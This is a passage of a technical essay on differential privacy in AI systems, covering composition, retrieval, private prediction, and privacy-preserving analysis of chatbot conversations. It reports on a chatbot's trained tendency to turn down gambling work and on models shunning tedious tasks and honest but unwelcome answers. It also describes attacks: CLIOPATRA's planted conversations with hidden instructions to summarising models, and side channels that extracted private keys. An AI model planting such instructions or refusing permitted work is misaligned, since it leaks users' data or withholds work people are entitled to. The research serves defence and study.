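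Whether this protection is useful depends on the choice of Θ. If Θ is too narrow, it leaves out what real attackers believe, and if it contains every distribution, the no-free-lunch theorem applies. Song and colleagues prove that small errors in Θ weaken the guarantee by a limited amount. If an attacker's probabilities for each dataset, given each secret, differ from those of some θ in Θ by a factor of at most 2, ε rises by at most 2 ln 2, so an ε of 1 becomes at most about 2.4.

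Choosing the secrets can also be awkward. Desfontaines imagines a referendum in which people vote in pairs and partners tend to agree. The designer can hide both votes together, or accept that the observer may know one partner's vote and hide only whether the other partner agreed.

Pufferfish privacy also lacks differential privacy's general composition rule, so two releases that are each safe may be unsafe together. Song and colleagues' Wasserstein mechanism works for any choice of secrets and distributions, but it can be slow to compute. It sets the noise according to how far the answer's distribution would have to shift if one secret replaced the other. In the outbreak where everyone or nobody has the flu, the count has to shift by 1,000. At ε = 0.1, the noise would be around 10,000 on a count that can't exceed 1,000.

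That outbreak is extreme, but Rezaei, Gao and Sarwate (2020), in *Influencers and the Giant Component*, find much the same problem in a standard model of contagion, where each newly infected person has one chance to infect each contact. If infections spread easily enough, the network contains a large cluster in which everyone gets infected or nobody does. In an example with 10,000 people, a cluster of about 4,000 and noise of at most 100, the published count is below 200 if the cluster isn't infected and at least 3,900 if it is. A reader of the count can then guess whether people with many contacts were infected, because they are the most likely to belong to the cluster. Rezaei and colleagues prove that any mechanism that leaves real doubt about whether the cluster was infected must add noise in proportion to the population. Their distribution of the data is plausible, which makes the no-free-lunch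 theorem a practical problem.

### When an agent's actions change its later data

Correlated records can be altered separately in the database, but this is harder to say of records that cause one another. Kifer and Machanavajjhala imagine that Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice and Charlie, who become friends there. Deleting Bob's account and all his connections leaves the link between Alice and Charlie, which would not exist if he had never joined. Tschantz and colleagues suggest stating exactly which effect a mechanism should limit. In this example, it would be the effect of Bob's decision to join, including its consequences for other people. They admit that such a social process is difficult to model accurately.

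A learned agent creates such consequences whenever it acts on what it has learned. Suppose the health office's agent quarantines some people based on Monday's count of infections. Tuesday's infections then depend on Monday's records. Changing one record on Monday could change hundreds on Tuesday, and group privacy for hundreds of records guarantees almost nothing.

The loss is in fact no greater than without feedback, provided that the agent sees only protected counts. Let y₁ and y₂ be the noisy counts for Monday and Tuesday, and suppose that Alice is in Monday's sample D₁ but not in Tuesday's. Then

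Pr[y₁, y₂ | D₁] = Pr[y₁ | D₁] · Pr[y₂ | y₁].

The second factor doesn't contain D₁. Once y₁ is fixed, the agent's choice of quarantine is the same whatever Alice's entry was, and so are the probabilities of everything that follows from it. Changing her entry therefore changes the product by a factor of at most e^ε, the same bound that would hold if the office had stopped on Monday. This is the post-processing property, with the outside world as part of the processing.

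If Alice is also in Tuesday's sample, her entry there can change the second factor by another e^ε with y₁ held fixed, bringing the total to 2ε. This is adaptive composition, the rule for queries that depend on earlier answers. Tschantz and colleagues prove both results in causal terms, as a single theorem about one variable that affects two others in sequence.

The argument is about changing Alice's entry, which doesn't affect her classmates' health. If she actually has the flu, she may infect them before the office has counted anyone, and noise in the count can't limit that effect.

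Yang-Zhao and Ng use this reasoning to make any reinforcement learning algorithm private. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it a numerical reward for the results of its actions. A trusted curator adds noise to each count before the agent sees it, and the agent chooses its action from the noisy count. The software also computes the reward from the noisy count, because a reward based on the true number of infections would introduce raw data into the training. With ε = 0.05 per round, a person included in all 100 rounds has a total ε of about 2.9 under advanced composition with δ = 10⁻⁶, compared with 5 under basic composition.

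This privacy protection gives the agent a noisy view of the epidemic. Yang-Zhao and Ng prove that the resulting error shrinks as the sample and ε grow, and their simulations on large networks show the same pattern. But one term in their error bound depends only on ε and the number of possible health statuses, so testing more people can't remove it.

The proof fails if a raw record affects later data by an unprotected path. Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot every night on that day's conversations, with ε = 0.1 for each conversation. On Monday, Alice tells the chatbot that she wants to stop gambling. The chatbot reads her message without noise and suggests a support group. She joins it and talks to the chatbot about it every day for a month. If Monday's conversation had been different, 30 conversations would have been different. Her ε is then 3 instead of 0.1, so the probability of an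 output can change by a factor of 20 instead of 1.1.

User-level privacy solves that part of the problem but doesn't cover the friends Alice brings to the support group, who may then talk to the same chatbot about it. An agent that can publish posts, send emails or keep notes for later tasks has many more unprotected ways to pass on what Alice told it. If it writes a public post based on her raw message, the post can influence any number of later records, and anyone who reads it learns about the message directly.

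### Joint differential privacy

An agent that serves individual users has to act on their raw data, because good advice depends on who receives it. Suppose a medical agent recommends insulin to a patient with probability 99 per cent if the patient has diabetes. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the probability of *not* recommending it can rise from 1 per cent to at most 1.1 per cent if the patient doesn't have diabetes, so the agent would recommend insulin to almost everybody. Yang-Zhao and Ng cite a general 2018 result by Shariff and Sheffet: under ordinary differential privacy, an agent that tailors its choices to each user can't bring its average shortfall from the best choices down to zero, however long it learns.

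Joint differential privacy avoids this by leaving a user's own recommendations out of what the mechanism has to protect. Let U and U′ be two sequences of users that differ only in user i, and let A₋ᵢ be all the recommendations to everyone else. The requirement is that, for every i and every set S of possible recommendations to the others,

Pr[A₋ᵢ(U) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A₋ᵢ(U′) ∈ S] + δ.

Even if all the other patients compare their advice, they can learn little about patient i. Vietri and colleagues applied this definition to reinforcement learning in 2020, with each user taking part in one episode, a series of interactions with the agent. Each record is a whole user, including how that user would respond to every possible recommendation. The definition therefore accounts for the effect of raw advice on the patient's own later symptoms within the episode.

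The agent can meet the definition by keeping a shared, differentially private summary of what has worked for past patients and combining it with the current patient's raw data to choose a treatment. Patient i's data can affect other patients' recommendations only through the summary, so the post-processing property of differential privacy protects that data.

The guarantee does not protect against someone who sees patient i's own recommendation, such as a pharmacist who reads the prescription. The same gap matters for an AI agent that negotiates a price, because the other party sees the agent's offers, which the definition leaves out. The definition also does not suit an epidemic. Yang-Zhao and Ng point out that each of their agent's actions affects the whole population, and the same person may appear in any number of rounds, so no episode belongs to a single user.

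### Continual observation

A system that learns over time usually publishes over time too. *Edit-Neighboring Data Streams and Privacy under Continual Observation* (Andersson, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a centre that tests one person at a time for COVID and publishes a running total of positive results. If each total were exact, anyone could find the latest result by subtracting the previous total from it. Differential privacy under continual observation, which dates from 2010, applies the usual inequality to the whole sequence of published totals. In the standard version, two streams of results are neighbours if they have the same length and differ at one step.

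Each result affects every later total, so adding separate noise to each total for 1,024 tests at ε = 1 would require a standard deviation of about 1,450 per total under basic composition. A better method divides the stream into blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 tests, and adds noise once to the sum of each block. Each test belongs to only 11 blocks, and any running total is the sum of at most ten blocks, so the noise in each total has a standard deviation of at most about 49.

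Feedback adds a requirement, because an agent's inputs depend on what the mechanism has already published. In the adaptive version of the definition, an adversary chooses each input after seeing all the outputs so far. At one step, the adversary submits two possible values, and the mechanism secretly receives one of them. The outputs the adversary sees must have nearly the same joint distribution whichever value the mechanism received. The secret value can influence later inputs only through the published outputs, the same condition as in the proof about quarantines.

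A mechanism can be private for inputs fixed in advance and still fail this test. One example publishes a random 64-bit code at the first step, receives a secret at the second, and reveals the secret at the third if the input there matches the code. For any fixed stream, the chance of a match is about one in 18 quintillion, so the mechanism satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and a negligible δ. But an adversary who has seen the code can submit it at the third step and learn the secret. The method with blocks passes the test because each block's sum has independent noise and adaptive composition covers it.

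### When one edit shifts everything after it

The standard definition changes the result of one test and leaves the rest in place. Andersson and colleagues point out that this doesn't describe someone's choice of whether to get tested at all. If Alice joins the queue, everyone behind her moves back one place, up to the first empty slot. If the results after hers alternate between positive and negative, the shift changes the result in every slot up to the empty one. Andersson and colleagues call the streams with and without Alice edit-neighbouring.

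Under this definition, the usual counters become much less accurate. Andersson and colleagues prove that if a counter adds noise that doesn't depend on the data, its error must grow at least roughly as fast as the cube root of the length of the stream. Under the standard definition, the error grows only with powers of the logarithm of that length.

Their solution is a counter that divides the stream into buckets of random length and updates at the end of each bucket by adding a noisy total. Suppose Alice joins in the middle of one bucket, moving everyone after her back one step. If the next bucket is one step longer, all the later buckets contain the same people as before. Only a few buckets' totals change, each by at most one, which ordinary noise can hide. The probabilities of bucket lengths one step apart differ by a factor of about e^ε, so an observer can't easily tell a longer bucket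 from an extra person. The counter also has to blur the times of its updates, because the exact times would reveal the lengths.

This brings the error back to about what it was under the standard definition, apart from a constant factor. To test the counter, Andersson and colleagues generated streams of 10,000 results in which the positive rate switched between 10 and 90 per cent every ten steps. An attacker who knew this schedule tried to detect whether someone had inserted an extra positive result at the start. To keep the attacker's advantage to 0.1, two counters designed for the standard definition needed errors nine and three times as large as the new counter's. The regular schedule makes it unusually easy to detect that an insertion has shifted the later results, and the researchers call it an idealised toy model.

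Andersson and colleagues describe concurrent work by Chan and colleagues (2026) that handles insertions when an adversary also chooses the inputs adaptively, with slightly more error. But if we broaden the definition of neighbouring streams to include any two whose running totals never differ by more than one, every private counter must have errors that grow much faster than a logarithm.

Shifts of this kind can also happen in training data. Google packed short documents together into VaultGemma's sequences, so leaving out one document could move the boundaries of the sequences after it. The zero-out definition Google used blanks one sequence and keeps the rest in place, which differs from never having collected the document.

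An AI agent's log is harder still. One extra web search near the start pushes every later entry back a step, and edit-neighbouring streams would cover that. But if the agent acts on what it finds, the content of later entries changes too. The new definition doesn't cover those changes, and the proof about quarantines covers them only if the agent saw the search result through a protected output.

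## Repeated queries, retraining and where the noise is added

An AI system draws on many people's data at once and may answer questions for years. This leads to two objections to using differential privacy. The first is that the system's output isn't a fixed function of any single user's record, so the guarantee has nothing to limit. The second is that every answer depends on the same training data, so privacy losses must add up until no protection remains.

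### One specified procedure

A mechanism takes the whole dataset as its input, so the objection about single records rests on a misreading of the definition. In the survey of a thousand AI systems, the published count depends on all the answers, but the guarantee limits how much any one answer can change the count's distribution.

The definition requires one specified procedure, M, because Pr[M(D) ∈ S] has no value otherwise. M can be long and complicated, and its later steps can depend on the outputs of earlier ones, but it must include every step that reads the data.

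A deployed chatbot combines many such steps. The developer pretrains a model on web text and fine-tunes it on conversations. A company then connects it to internal documents, other software stores notes about each user, and filters check inputs and outputs. A privacy analysis usually covers only one or two of these steps. VaultGemma's ε of 2, for example, covers pretraining. If a bank fine-tuned VaultGemma on its customers' emails without differential privacy, the resulting model would keep its guarantee for the pretraining data but have none for the emails.

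Removing near-duplicate images from a dataset is meant to improve privacy, but it can undermine the guarantee of differentially private training. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens when a developer removes the duplicates before training. The privacy analysis assumes that adding one image to the raw data adds one image to the training set. An attacker can break this assumption by planting N images that each closely resemble a target image but don't resemble one another. If the target is absent, the software finds no duplicates and keeps all N. If the target is present, every planted image counts as a duplicate of it, and the software deletes almost all of them.

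One raw record therefore changes about N training examples, and group privacy raises ε to about Nε. With 100 planted images, an ε of 0.1 becomes about 10. Debenedetti and colleagues write that deduplication "completely invalidates" the guarantee, which is a fair description when N is large. The developer could repair the analysis by treating deduplication and training as one mechanism, but would then have to limit how many other records one record can cause to be removed.

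Output filters that block any answer repeating training data word for word cause a different problem. The filter has to check every answer against the raw data, so the post-processing property no longer applies. A blocked answer confirms that the text was in the training data, even if the model never memorised it. Debenedetti and colleagues used this to find the cut-off date of the training data behind GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They also extracted private cryptographic keys from the training set of a public language model. Filters that look for suspicious patterns across many users' questions can reveal one user's questions to another, and guarantees about training data don't cover those questions.

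Under adaptive composition, a developer can change the system over time without losing the guarantee, provided each change depends only on protected outputs. But if an engineer reads users' raw conversations before deciding how to fine-tune the next version, that decision is part of the mechanism and has no noise added to it.

Users usually have to trust the developer's account of which procedure ran. In October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a system that learns from data on people's devices and has privacy guarantees that outsiders can verify. Such a system reduces how much users must take on trust, but somebody still has to decide which steps belong in the mechanism.

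### Noise in training and noise in answers

Whether repeated queries weaken the guarantee depends on where the noise is added. DP-SGD adds it during training, and post-processing a differentially private result doesn't weaken its guarantee, so a million answers from the finished model have the same ε as one. The guarantee holds even against someone who downloads the weights and computes all those answers themselves.

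The objection is right about a system that queries the data again for each answer. Suppose a hospital keeps its records in an ordinary database and adds fresh noise to every answer, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 each time. After 100 answers about the same records, basic composition gives a total ε of 10.

The advanced composition theorem, introduced earlier for DP-SGD, gives a smaller total. To see where its formula comes from, define the privacy loss of an output s as

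ln( Pr[M(D) = s] / Pr[M(D′) = s] ).

This is positive if s points towards D and negative if it points towards D′. It always lies between −ε and ε, and answers that point the wrong way cancel others. When the data are D, the average loss per answer is at most ε(e^ε − 1), which for small ε is close to ε². By a standard inequality for sums of bounded random quantities, the total loss from k answers exceeds k times that average by more than ε√(2k · ln(1/δ′)) with probability at most δ′. The k answers together therefore satisfy the definition with

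ε_total = √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

and an additive allowance of δ′. For 100 answers at ε = 0.1, with δ′ at one in a million, the two terms are 5.26 and 1.05, so the total is about 6.3.

For up to 34 answers with these settings, basic composition gives the smaller total. For 10,000 answers, the advanced theorem gives a total of 158, compared with 1,000 under basic composition, but neither total offers any practical protection. To keep the total near 1 over 10,000 answers, the hospital would need an ε of about 0.0018 per answer, and most of the answers would be too noisy to use.

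These totals allow for very unlucky outcomes, so they overstate what an observer typically learns. The lemma by Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath implies that 100 answers at ε = 0.1 can distinguish two datasets no better than 100 randomised responses, each truthful 52.5 per cent of the time. An observer who follows the majority of those responses is right about 69 per cent of the time. From ε = 6.3 alone, one could conclude only that the observer is right at most 99.8 per cent of the time.

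The hospital can also save its noisy answers. If somebody repeats a question, the software returns the stored answer, which reveals nothing more about the patients because it doesn't use their records again. However, the software has to recognise that the question is a repeat. Patient counts for "people with diabetes" and "diabetics" would get separate noise unless the software treats them as the same request.

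### Successive models

Noise added during training protects the training data however many times one model is queried, but developers keep releasing new models. Suppose a developer trains a new model from scratch every year, with an ε of 2 for each sequence. A sequence that stays in the training data for five years has a total ε of 10 under basic composition. The guarantee is weaker because somebody who has all five models can compare them.

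Advanced composition gives a looser bound at this size of ε, because its second term alone is 5 × 2 × (e² − 1), or about 64. Accounting software can give a tighter bound than either rule by treating the five training runs as one run with five times as many steps.

If most of the data in each year are new, the developer can reduce the total privacy loss by starting from last year's protected weights and training only on records that no earlier run has used. An old record then affects later models only through the protected output of the run that used it, so the later training is post-processing and adds no privacy loss for that record. A new record affects only the latest run. Each record therefore keeps an ε of 2, however many models the developer releases. This is a form of parallel composition, the rule that losses don't add up across mechanisms that use separate records.

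The rule works for sequences or conversations, each of which can belong to a single year, but not for users who talk to the chatbot every year. For user-level privacy, the developer has to add up the privacy losses from every run that includes any of a given user's data.

### Retrieved documents and the temperature bound

Many companies use retrieval to connect a language model to internal documents. When an employee asks a question, the software searches the documents and puts relevant passages into the model's context. The model reads those passages in raw form for every answer, so training the weights with differential privacy does not protect them.

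A language model already samples its tokens at random, which might provide enough privacy without added noise. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) derives a limit on the privacy loss that results from this sampling. It treats the whole system as a mechanism that takes a question and a dataset and returns a random message. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record.

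The derivation starts from the scores, called logits, that the model gives to each possible next token. Write ℓ_D(w) for the logit of token w when the dataset is D. At temperature T, the software picks w with probability

P_D(w) = exp(ℓ_D(w)/T) / Z_D,

where Z_D is the sum of exp(ℓ_D(v)/T) over all tokens v. Now assume that replacing D with a neighbouring dataset D′ changes every logit by at most Δ, whatever the question and the text so far. The numerator then changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/T). So does each term of the sum, and therefore Z_D itself. In the worst case the numerator rises while the sum falls, so

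P_D(w) ≤ e^(2Δ/T) · P_D′(w).

Each token therefore has an ε of at most 2Δ/T. The software generates a message of L tokens one after another, and each depends on the dataset and the tokens before it. By basic composition, the whole message satisfies

ε ≤ 2ΔL/T.

With Δ = 0.05, L = 200 and T = 1, the limit is 20. That is almost no guarantee, since e^20 is about 485 million. An observer who started with a one in a million belief that a record was in the dataset could end up 99.8 per cent sure of it. Advanced composition with δ′ at one in a million lowers the total to about 9.5, but that is still a very weak guarantee, and each further message raises the total.

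Raising the temperature lowers the limit but soon ruins the text. Getting ε down to 1 in this example would require T = 20. A token whose logit is 10 points above another's is 22,000 times as likely at T = 1 but only 1.65 times as likely at T = 20, so the output would be gibberish. Yang and Zhu propose choosing the temperature by weighing privacy against usefulness. They show that, in their model, usefulness falls as the temperature rises if the more useful messages also tend to have higher total logits.

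A bigger difficulty is that Yang and Zhu assume a value of Δ rather than measuring it. That value has to hold for every question, including one that asks directly for the contents of a confidential document. In the earlier example of a chatbot that says "yes" with probability 0.999 if its system prompt contains an instruction and 0.001 if it does not, at least one logit must change by 6.9 or more, so the limit for that single word is at least 13.8. If no document could change any logit by more than 0.05, retrieving documents would be of little use.

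Common sampling settings can also remove the guarantee altogether. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens and give all others a probability of zero. If a token is included under D but not under D′, the ratio of its probabilities is infinite. At temperature zero, this happens whenever the top token differs between D and D′.

### Private prediction

Private prediction makes each answer private by splitting the data among several models or prompts and combining their outputs so that no single record has much influence on the result.

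Suppose a group of hospitals divides its patients into 100 separate sets and trains one ordinary model on each. To answer a yes-or-no question, all 100 models vote, and the exponential mechanism picks the answer. One patient's record can affect only one model, so changing it changes at most one vote. At ε = 0.1, the mechanism picks the majority answer 73 per cent of the time when the vote is 60 to 40, as in the election described earlier, and 98.9 per cent of the time when it is 95 to 5. Private prediction therefore works well when the models agree. Each answer adds 0.1 to the total ε, so the totals for repeated queries still apply.

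Prompts can replace the models. Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, use this approach to turn sensitive texts, such as medical records, into artificial ones. The software puts each text in a batch into its own prompt and asks the same language model to write something similar. To choose the next token, it does the following:

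1. It collects a list of logits from every prompt in the batch.
2. It shifts each list so that its largest logit is c, and raises anything below −c to −c. This is another kind of clipping.
3. It averages the clipped lists, and samples one token from the average at temperature T.
4. It adds that token to the text so far in every prompt, and repeats.

Clipping and averaging the logits limits Δ, which ordinary sampling does not do. Each clipped logit lies between −c and c, so adding or removing one text in a batch of n changes the average by at most 2c/n. With c = 10 and n = 1,000, Δ is 0.02, which gives an ε of 0.04 per token at T = 1. Over 200 tokens, the total ε is 8 under basic composition and about 3.3 under advanced composition with δ′ = 10⁻⁶. Sampling a token from the averaged logits is already an instance of the exponential mechanism, so no extra noise is needed.

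If the texts are split into separate batches, each original belongs to only one batch, so the software can generate one artificial text from each batch without the privacy losses adding up. A developer can then train a new model on the artificial texts and let people query it without limit, because the noise was added before the queries.

The drawback is that an average of very different texts resembles none of them. Amin and colleagues tested this on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, with settings so weak that they gave no formal privacy. They scored how closely a collection resembled the original, with higher scores being better. Real reviews scored 0.87, and an earlier version of the method scored 0.13. Better prompts and a different version of the language model raised the method's score to 0.46, and grouping similar reviews into the same batch raised it to 0.65.

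The grouping must also be private, because it is part of the mechanism. When a differentially private clustering method was set to produce 500 groups of news articles, it found fewer than ten useful ones. Amin and colleagues therefore took the centres of the groups from a public dataset, without any privacy loss. They then used noisy counts to keep the 100 most popular groups, at an ε of about 0.1.

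Amin and colleagues get a smaller ε by replacing the average of a batch's logits with the median. When the texts in a batch are alike, their logits are often close, so one text can hardly move the median. But this ε depends on the actual data and output, which makes it a weaker guarantee than one that holds for every dataset. Publishing this ε could also reveal something about the texts.

### Reports on users' conversations

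AI companies also use language models to study how people use their chatbots. The model reads many private conversations and writes a report about them, which others may then publish. Differential privacy was designed for this situation, where one output draws on many people's data, but the best-known system of this kind doesn't use it.

That system is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) present as a way to find patterns in millions of conversations without people having to read them. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries into clusters and drops any cluster with too few conversations or users. Another model describes each remaining cluster, and a third checks the descriptions for private information.

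Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In 2026 the company used it to run studies for three outside research groups, each on about 250,000 conversations, and published the resulting descriptions and counts. It also used the system for its own *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which reports that about 0.002 per cent of conversations contained requests that broke the company's election rules.

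That figure helps explain why a company might avoid adding noise. It would amount to five conversations in a sample of 250,000, but the Laplace mechanism at ε = 0.1 typically changes a count by about 10. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Clio's developers also thought formal guarantees were difficult to apply to rich written descriptions.

Without noise, a minimum cluster size offers less protection than it seems to. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, of which 70 per cent show low frustration and 29 per cent medium. The system suppresses the high-frustration category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it exposes something about an identifiable person, group or organisation.

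An attacker can also add conversations. If the minimum cluster size is 50 and the attacker wrote 49 of the conversations in a cluster, its description can reveal information about the only other one. Differential privacy's guarantee holds even if the attacker wrote all the other records.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) turns this weakness into an attack. The attacker knows a few facts about someone, such as age, gender and a symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease. The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions to the models that write the summaries. In tests on a local copy of Clio, with invented medical conversations, the attack recovered the disease more often than an informed guess would. When the attacker answered only if the published description seemed to contain the disease, the answer was almost always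 right. Success varied greatly with the choice of language models and fell as the number of conversations grew, but some conversations remained exposed even in the largest test. The model that checks descriptions for private information flagged none of the leaks.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what the study would be about. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly selected from an enormous number of others, and then get past a review by Anthropic's staff. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results of the three studies and failed.

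Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't cover an attacker who also plants conversations. Outside researchers, or people they know, may now have a motive to do this and advance knowledge of a study's design. The audit is good evidence about people who only read the results. Anthropic's case on planted conversations depends on how much effort an attack takes, which could change as the company gives more researchers access.

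Random sampling gives limited protection if a study has no privacy guarantee of its own. Suppose a study samples 1 per cent of all conversations and would expose a particular conversation whenever the sample includes it. This resembles the earlier mechanism that publishes random people's records, with δ = 0.01. Anthropic argues that combining several studies wouldn't help an attacker much, because each uses a new sample and time window. That makes the same conversation unlikely to appear twice, but somebody with many conversations could still appear in several studies.

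In *Research highlight*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines accepts that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic was probably not sharing the data publicly. Anthropic has since published the results of the three studies, so this reason no longer applies to those studies. His main complaint is that Anthropic presented the design as private in itself without explaining why a provable guarantee was unnecessary.

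Google's Urania does a similar job with differential privacy. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the software finds the cluster centres with a private method and adds noise to each cluster's size. A language model then reads each conversation separately and picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The software adds noise to the keyword counts, and a language model writes each cluster's description from only the most common keywords.

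The total ε is the sum of the values for the centres, the sizes and the keywords, plus a value for the list if making it used private conversations. Counting keywords in hundreds of clusters uses no more ε than counting them in one, because each conversation belongs to a single cluster. The guarantee doesn't depend on the language models working as intended. A hidden instruction in a planted conversation can change that conversation's five keywords, but it can't make the model that writes the description repeat somebody else's words, because that model never sees a conversation.

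This protection reduces detail. With a total ε of 17, Urania found 72 per cent of the topics that a simplified copy of Clio found in the same conversations. With a total ε of 5, it found 8 per cent, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. A language model comparing the two systems' descriptions rated Urania's better in 62 to 70 per cent of cases. But when it scored the descriptions separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so this result is weak evidence that either system's descriptions were good.

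Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. At ε = 25 the attacker's answers became much less reliable, even though the theorem rules out practically nothing at that value. At ε = 50 the attack regained much of its reliability with some language models. The researchers chose these large values for comparison with Clio and do not recommend them.

Google has since reported a far smaller ε. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Google's Gemini chatbot to create or edit images. They report a total ε of at most 0.04 for each conversation, with δ = 0. An observer who starts out 50 per cent sure that a particular conversation is in the data can end up at most 51 per cent sure.

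A value of 0.04 looks surprisingly small for a study that sorted the conversations into roughly 800 clusters and measured 21 features of each. Dividing it equally among the features would leave less than 0.002 for each, and the noise would typically change a count by about 500, when the average cluster had only about 2,600 conversations.

Random sampling probably accounts for much of the difference. Suppose the software includes each conversation with probability q and then runs a mechanism with some ε on the sample. Write P_in for the probability of an output if a particular conversation is in the sample, and P_out if it isn't. If that conversation is in the full data, the probability of the output is

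q · P_in + (1 − q) · P_out ≤ (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · P_out.

If the conversation isn't in the full data, the probability is P_out. The guarantee for the full data is therefore ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). With a sampling rate q of 1 per cent, an ε of 1.6 for the sample becomes about 0.04. The smaller figure applies only if the observer doesn't know which conversations the software sampled. Tucker-Ray and colleagues say they sampled this way, but their section on privacy accounting doesn't give the rate, so readers can't tell how much protection a conversation has once it is in the sample.

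The guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each person, so somebody who had 50 such conversations would have a total ε of up to 2. The researchers dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations as an additional precaution. This preserves the guarantee only if they used the noisy sizes, because applying the rule to the exact sizes would be another unprotected step, like the deduplication of images.

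A report covers only the questions its authors asked, and answering each new question from the raw conversations weakens the privacy guarantee. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *SHIP* by publishing an artificial table. Analysts list the kinds of questions they want to ask. A language model identifies the attributes those questions involve, such as symptoms and recommended tests, and the software sorts each conversation into categories for every attribute. A differentially private method then generates invented records in which the categories are related in nearly the same way as in the real conversations.

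Analysts can query the table as often as they like without further loss of privacy, just as users can query a privately trained model. On questions with definite answers about WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, SHIP was on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method. It did less well on questions about long sequences in which users kept changing the subject, because a table of categories preserves little of the order in which subjects came up.

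## Why a model's own preference is not a record

Noisy counts, artificial tables and private training protect records that people supplied. In the casino example, the information to be hidden is instead the chatbot's own tendency to avoid gambling work, which training left in its weights. Training the chatbot with a small ε would not keep users from discovering this tendency.

1. Many training examples together produce the disposition, and no single one is necessary for it.
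2. Replacing any one example therefore leaves the disposition almost unchanged.
3. Differential privacy limits only what changes when one example changes.
4. A privately trained model can therefore keep the disposition, and its answers can reveal it.

Suppose that 20,000 fine-tuning conversations show an assistant turning down gambling work. The model learns to do the same even if the developer deletes one of them. With ε = 0.1 for each conversation, group privacy gives an ε of 2,000 for all 20,000, which is too large to limit what the model learns from them together. If only one conversation had shown the assistant turning down gambling work, private training would probably have suppressed the tendency, just as VaultGemma doesn't learn a fact found in a single sequence. A disposition that survives private training must therefore come from many records, or from something that isn't a record,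 such as the design of the training run.

The third step only restates the definition. The gap it leaves is deliberate, because a study or a model has to be able to learn general facts. A dataset-level property is a fact about a dataset as a whole, such as the share of conversations in which an assistant turns down gambling work.

The first step is the easiest to doubt, because nobody can list the examples behind a given tendency. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence for it in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They had 20 language models choose between pairs of tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Developers want models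 that will do tedious work, so the goals of training don't easily explain the first result. The researchers had no access to the models before fine-tuning, so they couldn't trace the source of either preference. But the models came from ten companies, and a single training example is unlikely to have caused preferences that so many of them share.

A developer could also write one page of rules and use it to generate thousands of training conversations. If that page counted as the record, differential privacy would require the chatbot to behave nearly the same way whatever rules the page contained, which would make writing them pointless.

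### Estimating a dataset's properties from a model

An observer can recover some dataset-level properties from a model's ordinary output. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* with the PropInfer benchmark. It uses ChatDoctor, a collection of patients' messages and doctors' replies. The team fine-tuned language models on sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the patients were female, then tried to recover that share from the finished models.

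Let P(x) be 1 if conversation x has a female patient and 0 otherwise. The property is then

r = (1/n) · Σ P(xᵢ),

where the sum runs over all n conversations. Replacing one conversation changes r by at most 1/n, or about 0.015 percentage points here. A mechanism can therefore hide any one patient's gender and still give away r almost exactly.

The simpler attack requires only the ability to query the model. The attacker has the model complete each of three openings, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", 2,000 times. Another language model then labels the gender of each invented patient, and the share of women is the estimate.

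The other attack requires similar conversations and knowledge of how the developer trained the model. The attacker fine-tunes about 40 models on datasets with known shares of women and counts how often certain words, such as "her" or "ovaries", occur in each model's output. The attacker then trains a statistical model to predict the share of women from the word counts.

The results depended on whether the developer trained the model to predict the whole conversation or only the doctor's reply. The table shows the average error in percentage points over the three shares.

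| Model | Whole conversation, generated patients | Whole conversation, word counts | Reply only, generated patients | Reply only, word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Pythia | 3.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 8.8 |

An attacker who always guessed 50 per cent would have an average error of 13.3 points. The simpler attack was therefore very accurate on models trained on whole conversations, but less accurate than always guessing 50 per cent on the others, which had never been trained to write the patient's part. The patients those models generated were still mostly women, as they had been before fine-tuning. Word counts helped for the two Llama models but hardly at all for Pythia.

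Asking directly for the percentage of female patients worked badly. For Llama 3 trained on whole conversations, the average error was 12.7 percentage points, about the same as always guessing 50 per cent. What the model wrote about patients contained the information, even though its direct answers were inaccurate.

The attack also estimated how common some diagnoses were. Mental disorders made up 5.1 per cent of another training set, and the estimate from Llama 3 trained on whole conversations was off by 0.6 percentage points. For childbirth, at 10.6 per cent, the error was 4.6 points. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had made the original model less likely to write about pregnancy.

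### Defences

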